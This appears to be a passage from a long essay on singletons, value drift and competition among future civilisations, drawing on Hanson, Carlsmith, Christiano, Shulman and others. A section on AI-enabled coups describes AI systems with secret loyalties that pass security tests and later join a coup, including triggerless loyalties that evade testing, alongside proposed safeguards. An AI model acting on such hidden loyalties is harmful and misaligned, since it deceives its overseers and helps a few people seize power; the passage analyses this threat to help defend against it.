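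A reader doubted that any government could enforce a ban on colonies. North Korea has the strictest limits on emigration in the world, the reader wrote, and thousands of people still escape every year. A ban on colonies would have to prevent every escape, forever. If the reader is right, Hanson has less reason to fear that humanity will stay at home, but a singleton would also be less able to prevent value drift.

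Supporters of a singleton could answer that it need not forbid expansion if it can send its rules with the colonists. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers such a future. The philosopher Robert Nozick used "nightwatchman state" to mean a government that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. If every probe carried a superintelligent nightwatchman, colonies would not have to wait fifty years for instructions from Earth and could develop as they liked within those rules. This is a strong reply to the claim that control and expansion are incompatible. However, the rules would have to be right from the start, since nobody could recall the probes. A nightwatchman limited to preventing violence would also not stop colonists from peacefully coming to want something worthless.

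### Decay without competitors

A singleton that never expanded might also deteriorate. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks why some systems improve with age while others decay. Programmers keep adding features to large software systems, and once-separate parts come to depend on one another. Each change then risks breaking something else, until it is easier to start again. Laws become tangled too, although governments sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older companies are no more likely to die than younger ones, but they grow more slowly. Empires have repeatedly risen and fallen.

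Industries with many companies keep improving even though the individual companies do not, and life on Earth has kept spreading into new environments even though every organism dies. In both cases, newcomers replace what has decayed. Innovation slows when a few companies dominate an industry, and Hanson argues that strict, globally coordinated regulation similarly slowed innovation in nuclear power. He leaves open whether global government would behave more like an open industry or a single ageing company, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

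The comparison is suggestive, but we cannot infer from it how quickly a world government would decay, or whether a superintelligent AI would decay at all. An AI might be able to rewrite its software from scratch when it became tangled. In the historical cases, decaying institutions also lost control, whereas the fear of permanent tyranny is about one that never does. A singleton that decayed might eventually lose control, though perhaps only after it had let everything else decay too. One reader suggested that a world government would do best to deal with threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights and leave most other matters to smaller units. That would preserve much of the competition that Hanson values, but would also leave more room for values to drift.

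Hanson later came to worry about the opposite problem. He invented futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He hopes it will be far more competent than existing governments, but in *Beware Competent World Govt* he admits he had overlooked what a competent world government might do with bad goals. If people told it to survive as long as possible and keep its residents happy, it might suppress rivals very effectively while the population slowly shrank towards extinction. With a demanding long-term goal that ruled out collapse, the same system might get humanity to the stars.

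Hanson makes a related argument in *Dangers of Competent Governance*. Weak government may be one reason the past had so much competition, which kept cultures suited to their circumstances. Better government could remove that pressure, so cultures with harmful habits would survive longer and become worse. Yet Hanson also says that he cannot think of a more promising remedy than futarchy for cultural drift, his term for cultural change that selection no longer keeps adaptive. So he too would now like a powerful institution to correct the direction of culture, though he wants to keep a culture able to survive and grow, while Yudkowsky wants to keep what humans care about.

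He has also advised people who want a world government not to hurry. He expects that the first attempt will promise more than it can deliver and leave people worse off, and that many will then vow never to try again. He thinks they should improve the machinery of government first. Someone who expects AI within a few years may doubt there is time for that.

### Ruling later generations

Even a competent government with good goals might wrong the people who come after it, as C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He observed that what we call humanity's power over nature is usually power that some people hold over others, and that earlier generations hold such power over later ones. He imagined a future age in which people learned to control what their descendants would want. Those descendants might have marvellous machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how they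 would use them. Within that age, a few hundred "conditioners" would make the decision for billions of people.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought they used to answer to the same moral law as their pupils. He called this law the Tao and believed every culture had recognised it. A Roman father who told his son that it is sweet to die for one's country was passing on what he believed to be true. If he had not believed it, and had only found patriotic sons useful, he would have been treating the boy as a farmer treats poultry. Lewis expected the conditioners to regard all values as facts of nature that they could alter, which would leave them no moral law to guide them. They would follow their own impulses, and everyone who came later would be their slaves.

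Carlsmith thinks this picture fits plans to align AI uncomfortably well. Anyone who builds an AI to govern the future according to human values is choosing what later minds will want, and many people working on this share the view of morality that Lewis feared. A democratic process would not fully answer Lewis's objection. Even if everyone now alive had a vote, as under coherent extrapolated volition, the voters would be a tiny fraction of the people and other minds who had to live with the result.

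Lewis was a moral realist: he thought moral truths hold whatever anyone believes. Carlsmith doubts this but does not dismiss it, and he agrees that if Lewis is right, it matters enormously that powerful people keep recognizing those truths. If Lewis is wrong, his argument applies far too widely. The Roman father would be a tyrant whatever he taught his son, and so would anyone who raises a child to share. A small child has no settled values for a parent to consult, so someone has to help form them.

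Carlsmith also distinguishes creating a person from changing one. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can push it towards another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. Pushing the boulder determines what the next person will want, but it is different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain. Most of our influence on distant generations is like pushing the boulder, because what we do affects which people are born.

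Carlsmith thinks Bob is also free, even if you predicted every choice he would make. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier causes explain it. Bob can think for as long as he likes and act on what he cares about, and nobody is coercing him. If you found out that someone had created you because you would want the career you now have, you would be just as able to resign as before.

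This answers Lewis's claim that shaping later people's values must enslave them, but much of his concern remains. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. None of them objects, yet it still looks like tyranny. Creators also have duties to the people they create, and may misjudge what those people will need, or what the creators themselves would approve of after more thought. How someone changes an existing mind matters too. Carlsmith is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He warns that AI training is closer to adjusting neurons, since developers repeatedly alter a system that may already have goals of its own. If such systems deserve moral concern, this might amount to brainwashing.

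Carlsmith allows exceptions for self-defence. He would fire a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop the Nazi from shooting five children. But he would not fire it at someone who peacefully stacked paperclips in her garden, however pointless he found her hobby. The threat to the children justifies the dart, and a difference in values alone would not be enough.

A singleton that prevents value drift would find it hard to respect these distinctions. Its founders might begin by creating people like Bob, who are content with the values they have. But people change during their lives, and some of Bob's neighbours will come to want things the founders would have hated. The singleton must then either let them change or interfere with people who already exist and have harmed nobody. Taxes of the kind Bostrom proposed would interfere less than altering brains, but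 they would still fall on people because of how they chose to live. The moral case for stopping violence is therefore much stronger than the case for stopping peaceful change.

Carlsmith does not conclude that we should leave the future alone, because if nobody tries to shape later values, then chance, natural selection and whoever is less scrupulous will shape them, and he sees no reason to think that this is better in principle. He wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irreversible decision. One of his readers proposed letting each generation undo whatever the previous one had decided, provided it left the next generation the same right. A singleton could enforce that rule without fixing any other value, but it would have to accept a great deal of drift.

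### Who would control the AI?

Control may fall to even fewer people than Lewis's few hundred conditioners. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and they fail if enough of these people refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

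Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. First, a head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Second, the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots with such loyalties might pass every security test, enter service, and then take part in a coup on the orders of someone outside the army. Third, a few senior people in a company or government could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. They could use it to increase their power step by step, even if they commanded no robot soldiers at the start.

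They propose safeguards meant to keep several groups involved. AI developers should forbid uses that could help someone seize power, enforce those rules against their own leaders, and audit their systems for secret loyalties. Developers should also share their most capable systems with a range of other institutions, so that nobody has sole access to them. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's robots turned out to be secretly loyal to someone, robots from the other suppliers might be able to stop them.

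*AI Integrity* (2026) adds proposals for finding secret loyalties in AI that the American government uses. The hardest kind to detect would need no trigger. The model would work towards its hidden master's goals in every situation, so testers could not expose it by finding a password. *AI Integrity* recommends strict limits on who can reach the systems used to build advanced AI, records that nobody can alter, and programmes to catch disloyal staff. It also recommends that intelligence agencies test that security, and that private companies deliberately try to corrupt models to see whether anyone notices. These measures would protect better against foreign spies and rogue employees than against a president, who may have authority over the agencies running the tests.

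Designing the AI well does not remove the danger, because people could use an AI that works perfectly to stage a coup. If engineers learned to build systems that did exactly what their operators intended, an army of those systems would never turn on its commander, but it would also obey the commander's order to arrest the parliament. Engineers could design the systems to refuse illegal orders, and they probably should, but this would protect the parliament only as long as nobody with access to the systems could retrain or replace them.

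Any plan for a benevolent singleton depends on the people who build the AI and switch it on. They could change a design meant to serve all of humanity so that it served only a few people, and outsiders might not be able to tell. Someone who rushed to do this could also lose control to the AI, because they would have removed the other people who might have noticed that it had goals of its own.

Rival governments and companies could reduce both risks by inspecting the AI before it was switched on. But once it became a singleton, it would have no outside rivals, and anyone checking on it would need its permission. The safeguards against a coup would therefore be weakest after it had taken control, when a hidden loyalty would do the most harm.

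## Whether competition removes what people value

The dangers of a single controlling power would be easier to accept if competition were certain to eliminate joy and consciousness. Bostrom feared it might, because agents who spend part of their income on enjoyment could fall behind agents who spend everything on growth. How far they fall behind depends on how large their disadvantage is and how long the competition lasts.

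### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that people who spend something on music, friendship and rest own 99 per cent of all resources, and that rivals who spend only on growth own 1 per cent. In each period, the people grow 1 per cent less than their rivals. If c stands for this handicap, the ratio of the people's holdings to their rivals' after n periods is

99 × (1 − c)ⁿ

If c is 0.01, the ratio falls to 1 after about 460 periods, so each side owns half. After another 460 periods, the rivals own 99 per cent.

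But growth in space may end long before that, because about 73 doublings are enough to get from one star to every star in the observable universe. If the people lose 1 per cent relative to their rivals at each doubling, the ratio of their holdings to their rivals' falls from 99 to about 48 by the time every star is taken, and they still own about 98 per cent of everything.

The people would keep less if they had a bigger handicap or a weaker start. With a handicap of 10 per cent per doubling, they would finish with about 4 per cent. If the two sides began level, a handicap of 1 per cent per doubling would leave the people with about a third. The calculation also assumes that everyone can keep what they hold once expansion stops. If competition continued for another million years, even people who started with 99 per cent would need a handicap below about five parts in a million per year to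 keep half.

Values also have to pass from one generation to the next. Quiverfull is a Christian movement whose members reject birth control and welcome large families. If every couple had ten children who all stayed in the movement, it would grow fivefold each generation. If eight of the ten left, the remaining two would only replace their parents. Losing descendants to other values has the same effect as growing more slowly, so it counts as part of the handicap too.

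### A race with no finish

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a race to colonise space that lasts long enough for selection to decide how the leaders behave. Ships, which he calls "seeds", travel between stars, which he calls "oases". A seed that lands at an empty oasis founds a colony, which grows and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in what they want, or that their wants can change, and that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it. After a long time, the colonists at the front will be those whose way of life carries them outward at the highest average speed a lineage can sustain, whatever the first colonists cared about.

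Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and let A be the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A were above 1 at the front, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, accept fewer surviving offspring, and pull ahead without dying out. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until N/A falls to 1. A colony might turn most of a solar system into a million ships, only one of which arrives.

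The colonists would also spend enormous resources on sturdier ships. If a seed faces the same risk of destruction in every light year, halving that risk replaces A with its square root. A colony that had to launch a trillion ordinary seeds could do as well with a million sturdier ones, so it would be willing to spend a million times as much on each.

Hanson's model also has less bleak implications. Selection favours extreme patience, because colonists will make any investment whose returns keep up with the wave, however long they take. They would not start colonizing in earnest until growth at home had begun to slow. The model also allows for large regions of unused resources behind the front, although the paper's title suggests that the wave burns everything. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up and have little interest in slow local projects, so someone with other interests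 could, in principle, stay and use what they left.

*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and does not claim that this race is inevitable. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but little is coordinated on larger scales, which is why biologists can predict so much from selection alone.

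The number of generations in the race is also uncertain. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act. If ships can travel much further, there may be very few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then copy itself and send probes to every star in its galaxy. With only two rounds of launches, selection would have far less opportunity to change what the colonists want. However, a civilisation that expected rivals might choose a faster and more wasteful method.

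### Traps that everyone would like to escape

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" made the same worry much more general. The title comes from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for the destructive side of modern civilisation. Alexander used the name for situations in which competition makes everyone give up something they value. In the passage that LessWrong uses to define such a trap, competitors find that they can "throw some other value under the bus for improved X", where X is whatever the competition rewards. Those who do it prosper and those who refuse die out. Eventually everyone has sacrificed the value, and their relative positions are about the same as before.

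For example, suppose a lake has a hundred fish farms, each of which pays to filter its waste. One farmer stops filtering and can charge less. The others have to stop filtering too or go out of business, and soon they are all farming in dirty water. Nobody wanted this, and each farmer would still vote for a rule that made everyone filter.

Alexander thought people had kept much of what they value partly because resources are sometimes plentiful, human bodies limit how hard anyone can work, and companies have to please their customers. He feared that technology would weaken these protections. Like Bostrom, he hoped for a power strong enough to stop the competition.

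*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than 100 per cent. That is plausible for the fish farmers, who might each spend a little on catching cheats even if they would earn more by leaving that to others. But generosity that brings no return is a competitive handicap, so the unselfish 5 per cent helps in the long run only if enough of it goes towards making cooperation work.

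Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay fails to separate two problems that need different solutions. The fish farmers share an interest in escaping, so an enforceable agreement would solve their problem. Two civilisations racing to colonise space may be in the same position, even if one wants happy people and the other wants paperclips, because both would prefer to reach the galaxies without burning most of them on the way. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help agents make such agreements.

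An agreement to slow down fails when one side wants to race. Carlsmith's example is "locusts", agents that want only to spread and consume as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maker would refuse, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. Locusts have no such reason to hold back, so offering to slow down if they do too is pointless. They would also enjoy an arms race. Carlsmith later regretted the name, because it suggests vermin, and proposed "power maximisers".

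### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose influence long before anyone reaches another star. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that this could happen even if no AI rebels and nobody plans a coup. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. Institutions that keep spending heavily on people may lose out to competitors that don't.

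The losses could also reinforce one another. Once automated companies earn most of their income from each other, they have less reason to please human customers. They may use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit machines, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has a reason to pass them. Voters could object, but threatening to strike or withhold taxes would no longer give them much leverage.

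Carlsmith accepts that human workers will not stay competitive, but he separates the work from the values that guide it and from whatever those values protect. Parents may hire a guard for their children. The guard does the work, the parents' love is the reason for it, and the children benefit. People might likewise hire AIs to earn money and fight on their behalf, then use the proceeds however they liked. People's values would then still guide much capable labour, provided people kept the wealth and legal rights to command it.

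A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets would help, since companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them. An economy of staple makers and paperclip makers could trade successfully without producing anything a person would value. Markets therefore protect human values well only while people have plenty to spend.

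At the July 2025 workshop where Carlsmith gave a shorter version of his talk, another speaker applied the idea to whole societies. According to notes by the AI researcher Rylan Schaeffer, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer 2025), the speaker argued that institutions affect both how well people live and how well their society competes. On this view, a technology that looks harmless can lower welfare if it gives an advantage to institutions that treat people worse. Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

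The mechanism is plausible, but it does not show how quickly institutions would change. Some governments already get much of their income from oil and depend relatively little on their citizens' work. Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and it has used the money largely for the public. Equatorial Guinea found oil under a dictatorship, and most of its people stayed poor. When a government needs its citizens less, it seems to lose a reason to treat them well, but it does not seem forced to treat them badly. But Norway has not had to compete with a neighbour that gained a large advantage by abandoning its citizens, which is the kind of pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

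### Copying whatever wins

The best-known reply to these fears borrows an idea from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then win with the same method, because an extra mark never hurts. Paul Christiano applied this idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumed that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence, such as money, energy or military strength, can later be used for almost any purpose.

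On this view, someone who wants a happy future and someone who wants paperclips should behave identically for a very long time. Both save, invest, build factories and defend their territory, and they differ only in what they finally do with their wealth. If people hold 99 per cent of the world's resources when the competition begins, they should hold roughly 99 per cent when it ends. The handicap in the growth calculation is close to zero because nobody has to spend anything on happiness until further growth is no longer worthwhile.

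Carl Shulman, who had argued for a singleton in the debates of 2008, estimated how small the handicap might be in space. He imagined "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, racing against locusts. Both send out self-copying probes carrying engineering knowledge and maps of the sky. The Eudaimonians' probes also carry instructions to start creating good lives once expansion ends. These instructions might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the locusts. Bad luck, such as hitting a meteorite, would make far more difference.

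The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to catch, so the race has an end. If space were infinite and every galaxy reachable, even this tiny delay would eventually let the locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. Shulman added that computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so probes should mutate far less than animals do. He also thought the Eudaimonians would stop burning resources for speed as the last free galaxies filled up. An even split with the locusts would still give them half of what they could have had alone.

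Hanson's work allows for this. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes colonists who use their resources themselves once they have fallen too far behind the front, and Hanson pointed to that part in the discussion of Shulman's argument. Another commenter agreed that people who controlled much of the early frontier could control much of what was finally left, as long as they competed as hard as anyone else at first, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding it in a person.

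A sceptical reader asked who would pay to send happiness to other galaxies when they would gain nothing from it. Shulman answered that launching the first probes would take a huge collective effort, and that it is hard to get excited about spreading for its own sake. The reader also worried that the probes might suffer, or that colonists would have to spend everything on defence. Shulman thought probes would use little of their mass for computing, so any suffering on the journey would be small compared with the happiness afterwards. The reader became less pessimistic, though defence remains a serious gap in the argument.

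### Where copying fails

Shulman's probes start with the right instructions, but Christiano was writing about people who still have to give those instructions, and Wei Dai questioned whether they would give good ones. Many people care more about the next few decades than about the distant future, so they will spend wealth that an AI with long-term goals would save. Christiano treated this as a one-time loss, after which the people who do care about the future can compete on equal terms. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. If people spent nine-tenths of humanity's wealth on short-term projects, and would have regretted this on reflection, the loss would be large even if the remaining tenth kept pace.

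Wei Dai also thought that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will respect the owner's mistakes too, and so may lose to an AI that expertly pursues its own goals. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that follows broad wishes, such as gaining influence its owner can use later while keeping the owner in control, rather than one that obeys orders such as "start a car company". The AI would have to judge what its owner would prefer if the owner thought it over. Wei Dai and another participant, riceissa, remained puzzled about what would happen when the owner disagreed with that judgement. Christiano accepted that people might also hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

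Even perfectly informed agents may be unable to copy each other's strategies. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a game between two sides, A and B. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and the destruction of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first. It can surrender, wait, or attack with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of destroying both sides. If A waits, B gets the same choices, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

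B would attack, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, and attacking is worth 1.8. But surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders, even though it had the same weapon and the first chance to use it. A loses because it would rather live in B's world than risk having no world. This cannot happen in noughts and crosses, where one player's loss is always the other's gain.

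Carlsmith lists several other ways good values could be at a disadvantage. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal when their rivals are willing to. The most effective strategy may involve tyranny or great suffering, in which case copying it would destroy some of what the good agents wanted to protect. He thinks a century of success for liberal societies is weak evidence that they will always compete well. Good agents may also have to protect fragile human bodies, and may find it harder to persuade others to adopt their values. Rivals who never ask whether they are making a mistake may get ahead, even if they would regret it later.

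Readers of Carlsmith's talk added the possibility that one side could destroy everything. Some theories in physics allow for vacuum decay, in which a region of space would collapse into a more stable state and the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light. If someone with few resources could start this, then owning 99 per cent of the universe would give no protection. A commenter put the chance that it is possible at about 40 per cent. The same person put the chance that space favours defenders at 80 per cent, because attackers have to carry weapons over huge distances. On that view, leaving locusts alone would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value. But the commenter admitted that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they could not dodge.

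When an audience member raised the point, Carlsmith conceded that it is easy to think of some value system that would beat ours, since we can choose from every possible one. Such values matter only if someone builds agents with them or existing agents drift towards them. He thinks existing agents might drift this way, even in a world without true locusts, because agents who begin by wanting power as a means can come to want it for its own sake, and those who do may then gain an advantage.

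### The cost of staying the same

Once agents are clever and disciplined enough to copy any winning strategy ("strategy-stealing"), their share of the future would no longer depend on what they want. Some writers call this separation of values from success "decoupling". The values present at that point would then persist, largely unaffected by competition.

Sceptics reply that agents must also make sure their successors share their values, which is harder for some agents than for others. An AI company that wants its models to care about human welfare faces the lag Wei Dai described in his argument for a singleton with every new design, while a company that only wants its next model to be powerful doesn't need to check the model's values.

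If the sceptics are right, selection would not favour complete indifference to values either. An agent whose successors have nothing in common with it leaves no lineage that could keep winning. The best strategy would be to preserve some things and let others change, in a balance that depends on circumstances. When resources are plentiful and the technology is new, reckless agents can claim a lot before careful ones have finished checking. Caution is less of a disadvantage once there is little left to claim.

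Supporters of decoupling expect AIs to avoid the problem by keeping their goals in a separate part of the program and copying that part unchanged into every new version. Present AI systems have no such part. Their goals, so far as they have any, are spread through the same network as their knowledge. Even a future system with a separate goal component might interpret its goals differently once its understanding of the world changed. For example, an AI told to protect "people" would have to decide whether that included ems once they existed.

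Competition of this kind would also hurt fanatics. An agent that only wants to make paperclips has to check its successors as carefully as one that wants human happiness, so it would lose to agents that check less carefully. One sceptic of decoupling therefore thought the universe was less likely to end up full of something worthless. This writer thought the winners would be more like an unfamiliar species with changing interests of its own, and guessed that a future under them would be worth about a tenth of one under human control.

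### Whether competition would produce our values again

Millidge goes further and argues that competition may keep producing values we would recognise. In his December 2025 keynote, he pointed out that there are a great many kinds of plankton, even though they have competed intensely for a very long time in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If competition left one ruthless winner, we would expect only one kind. But an organism has only so much energy, so it cannot be good at everything, and every successful species creates openings for others that feed on it or avoid it. The more common a species becomes, the more its rivals gain by specialising in beating it.

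Carlsmith makes a related point with a shark and a gorilla, each of which would win in its own habitat. If no strategy beats all the others, competition won't produce a final winner. But variety alone isn't enough to preserve what people value, since an ocean with a thousand kinds of plankton may contain nobody who enjoys being there.

Millidge's main argument is therefore that fierce competition produced human values in the first place. Affection helps animals find allies, curiosity leads them to explore, and anger deters others from cheating them. He argues that all of these arose because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Societies then turned them into ideas such as honour, charity and justice, which they could teach to people who had never met. If this is right, he says, the belief that competition must destroy everything we value is mistaken. He also doubts that freedom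 from competition protects values, because a population under no pressure tends to drift in strange directions that nobody wanted.

He says his conclusion depends on several conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power and be able to gain from working together. They must meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and communicate well. Cheating must be possible, since many of our values exist to prevent it. The agents must also be unable to calculate every consequence of their actions. People follow a rule against stealing partly because they cannot work out exactly when a theft would benefit them.

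AIs might not meet these conditions. One could become far more powerful than the rest, though Millidge notes that being stronger than any single rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together. AIs that could read one another's code might cooperate perfectly and have no need for trust or loyalty. Others might merge instead of trading, or be able to calculate the best moment to betray a partner. Millidge thinks AIs may well cooperate better than people do, but accepts that they might do so without anything a philosopher would call a value.

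The condition of roughly equal power is the most worrying for people. Cooperation is worthwhile when each side has something to offer, and Millidge's AIs would have good reasons to keep their promises to one another. He gives much less reason to think they would keep promises to humans, who would be slow, expensive and easy to ignore. He suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part, and giving as many AIs as possible values that overlap with ours, so that they would unite against any that turned hostile. The second suggestion depends on people shaping the AIs' values beforehand, so it does not show that competition alone would make AIs care about people.

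Competition led to love and music at least once, on a planet of warm-blooded animals with helpless young, but this does not show that it produces them reliably. As Bostrom observed about progress in general, we would see this history however unlikely it was. Independent cases are better evidence. Many social animals cooperate, and some play, so competition may commonly produce these traits. We have no comparable set of cases for a sense of humour or a love of art.

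Carlsmith's picture of a world of locusts is less grim than the name suggests. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit rivals, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might keep changing as new strategies appeared, as ecosystems do. He was less sure that they would feel pleasure, and he expected them to cooperate with the strong but show little kindness to the weak. He compared the result to nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He still thought unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and that this was reason enough not to simply allow it.

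### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Researchers can start to measure the size of the handicap now. They could compare AI systems carefully designed to respect people's interests with similar systems built only to perform well, and follow both over several generations of models. If the careful systems fall behind once and then keep pace, Christiano's view looks more plausible. If the gap reopens with each new design, the sceptics of decoupling are probably right. A gap of 1 per cent would have little effect over five generations but a large one over five hundred, so it matters whether the gap shrinks as the technology matures.

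Researchers could also ask AI systems to train their own successors many times in a row and measure how far the goals move at each step. Both sides expect careless copying to cause errors, so it would be more useful to measure the resources needed to prevent them than to show that goals move. If increasingly capable systems can check their successors using very few resources, competition should gradually have less influence on values.

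Researchers could test Millidge's argument with groups of AI agents that deal with one another repeatedly. Some agents should have nothing to offer the others, because cooperation among equals, which nearly everyone expects, would show little. The researchers could then check whether the stronger agents keep agreements with the weaker ones even when they would gain by breaking them. If they still do after many rounds in which the most successful agents replace the rest, that would be some reason to think competition can preserve concern for the weak.

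How companies and governments treat people who no longer work will test the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If they keep serving these people as AI takes over more jobs, even in countries under strong pressure from rivals, then their service depends less on needing human labour than Kulveit and colleagues fear. If services and rights decline first where people are least needed, the argument will look much stronger.

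The questions about space, such as how far a probe can travel without stopping and whether a small force can hold a star system against a large one, depend mainly on physics and engineering. Astronomy might also provide evidence. Hanson's model implies that a wave of colonisation would appear as a wall of activity at some distance from us, and that the regions it had crossed would lack the resources that allow the fastest growth. If astronomers found such a wall and saw colonists behind it using other stars in slow, elaborate ways, that would be evidence that some colonists had stopped racing and turned to other activities.

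## What past changes in human values show

Hanson argues from history that we should accept value drift, since our values already differ from our ancestors' and few of us wish they didn't. This history is reassuring about the future only if values did change a lot, the results were tolerable, and future change will be of a similar kind.

### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

In 1982 the archaeologist Ian Morris was working in a Greek farming village when an old man rode past on a donkey. His wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) attributes both the man's answer and his own surprise at it to how societies get their energy.

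On Morris's account, hunter-gatherers tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers tend to accept hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn coal, oil and gas favour equality and tolerate very little violence. Morris thinks each way of life rewards the values that suit it, and that we will abandon ours when they stop being useful. He discusses only attitudes to hierarchy and violence, but suspects other values would show a similar pattern.

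If Morris is right, values have changed greatly at least twice, and the second change reversed the first on equality. But it is hard to say that no disaster followed. *The Evolution of Value Systems* (Bisin 2017), a review of Morris's book, raises the old puzzle of why farming spread when it arguably left people worse off. Part of Morris's answer is that intensive farming destroyed the habitat of the wild plants and animals that foragers ate, so their neighbours' choice to farm made foraging harder. A forager who valued equality would see the ten thousand years of kings, serfdom and slavery that followed as a disaster, and most people today would agree about slavery.

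Bisin doubts that energy determines values as closely as Morris thinks. Morris compared countries' scores on a scale from traditional to secular values with the share of their economies outside farming. That share accounts for only 24 per cent of the variation in scores. The few countries that still depend heavily on farming have traditional values, but values vary widely among industrial countries. Values may also cause economic change. Hard work, patience and openness to invention probably helped England to industrialise, and people with those habits then did better in the industrial economy.

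In another review, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Pitetti (2017) questions whether the industrial world is as egalitarian as it looks. As a student doing research in Kenya, Morris found he had to hire local women to fetch water and cook, and he concluded that a farming society had pushed him into accepting hierarchy. Pitetti replies that Kenya belongs to the same global economy as England, so Morris had relied on poor people's labour at home too, without having to see it. People's stated values may therefore have changed more than the values they live by.

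Hanson welcomes the book in his 2015 review, *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, but disagrees about the most recent change. He accepts that selection shaped the values of foragers and farmers, because both eras were long and people were so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another. But the industrial era has lasted fewer than a dozen generations, and most people are now too rich for that kind of selection. Surveys suggest that individuals change their values as they get richer. Hanson guesses that human values have always depended on wealth.

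This weakens Hanson's appeal to precedent. The changes people today are most likely to welcome, such as support for democracy and equality between the sexes, came when selection was weak, while selection produced the farmers' acceptance of hierarchy. In the same review, he expects an economy of ems on subsistence wages to reverse the changes that wealth brought. By his own account, then, the last two centuries are little evidence of how much we would like the results of fierce competition.

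### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about morality, religion, family and authority since 1981. Some social scientists expected the answers to become more alike as the world grew richer and more connected. Jackson and Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions from every round of the survey. For each question, they put the countries' average answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely they varied.

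The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerating other people's choices, and rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable. In the first survey round for each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest round, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

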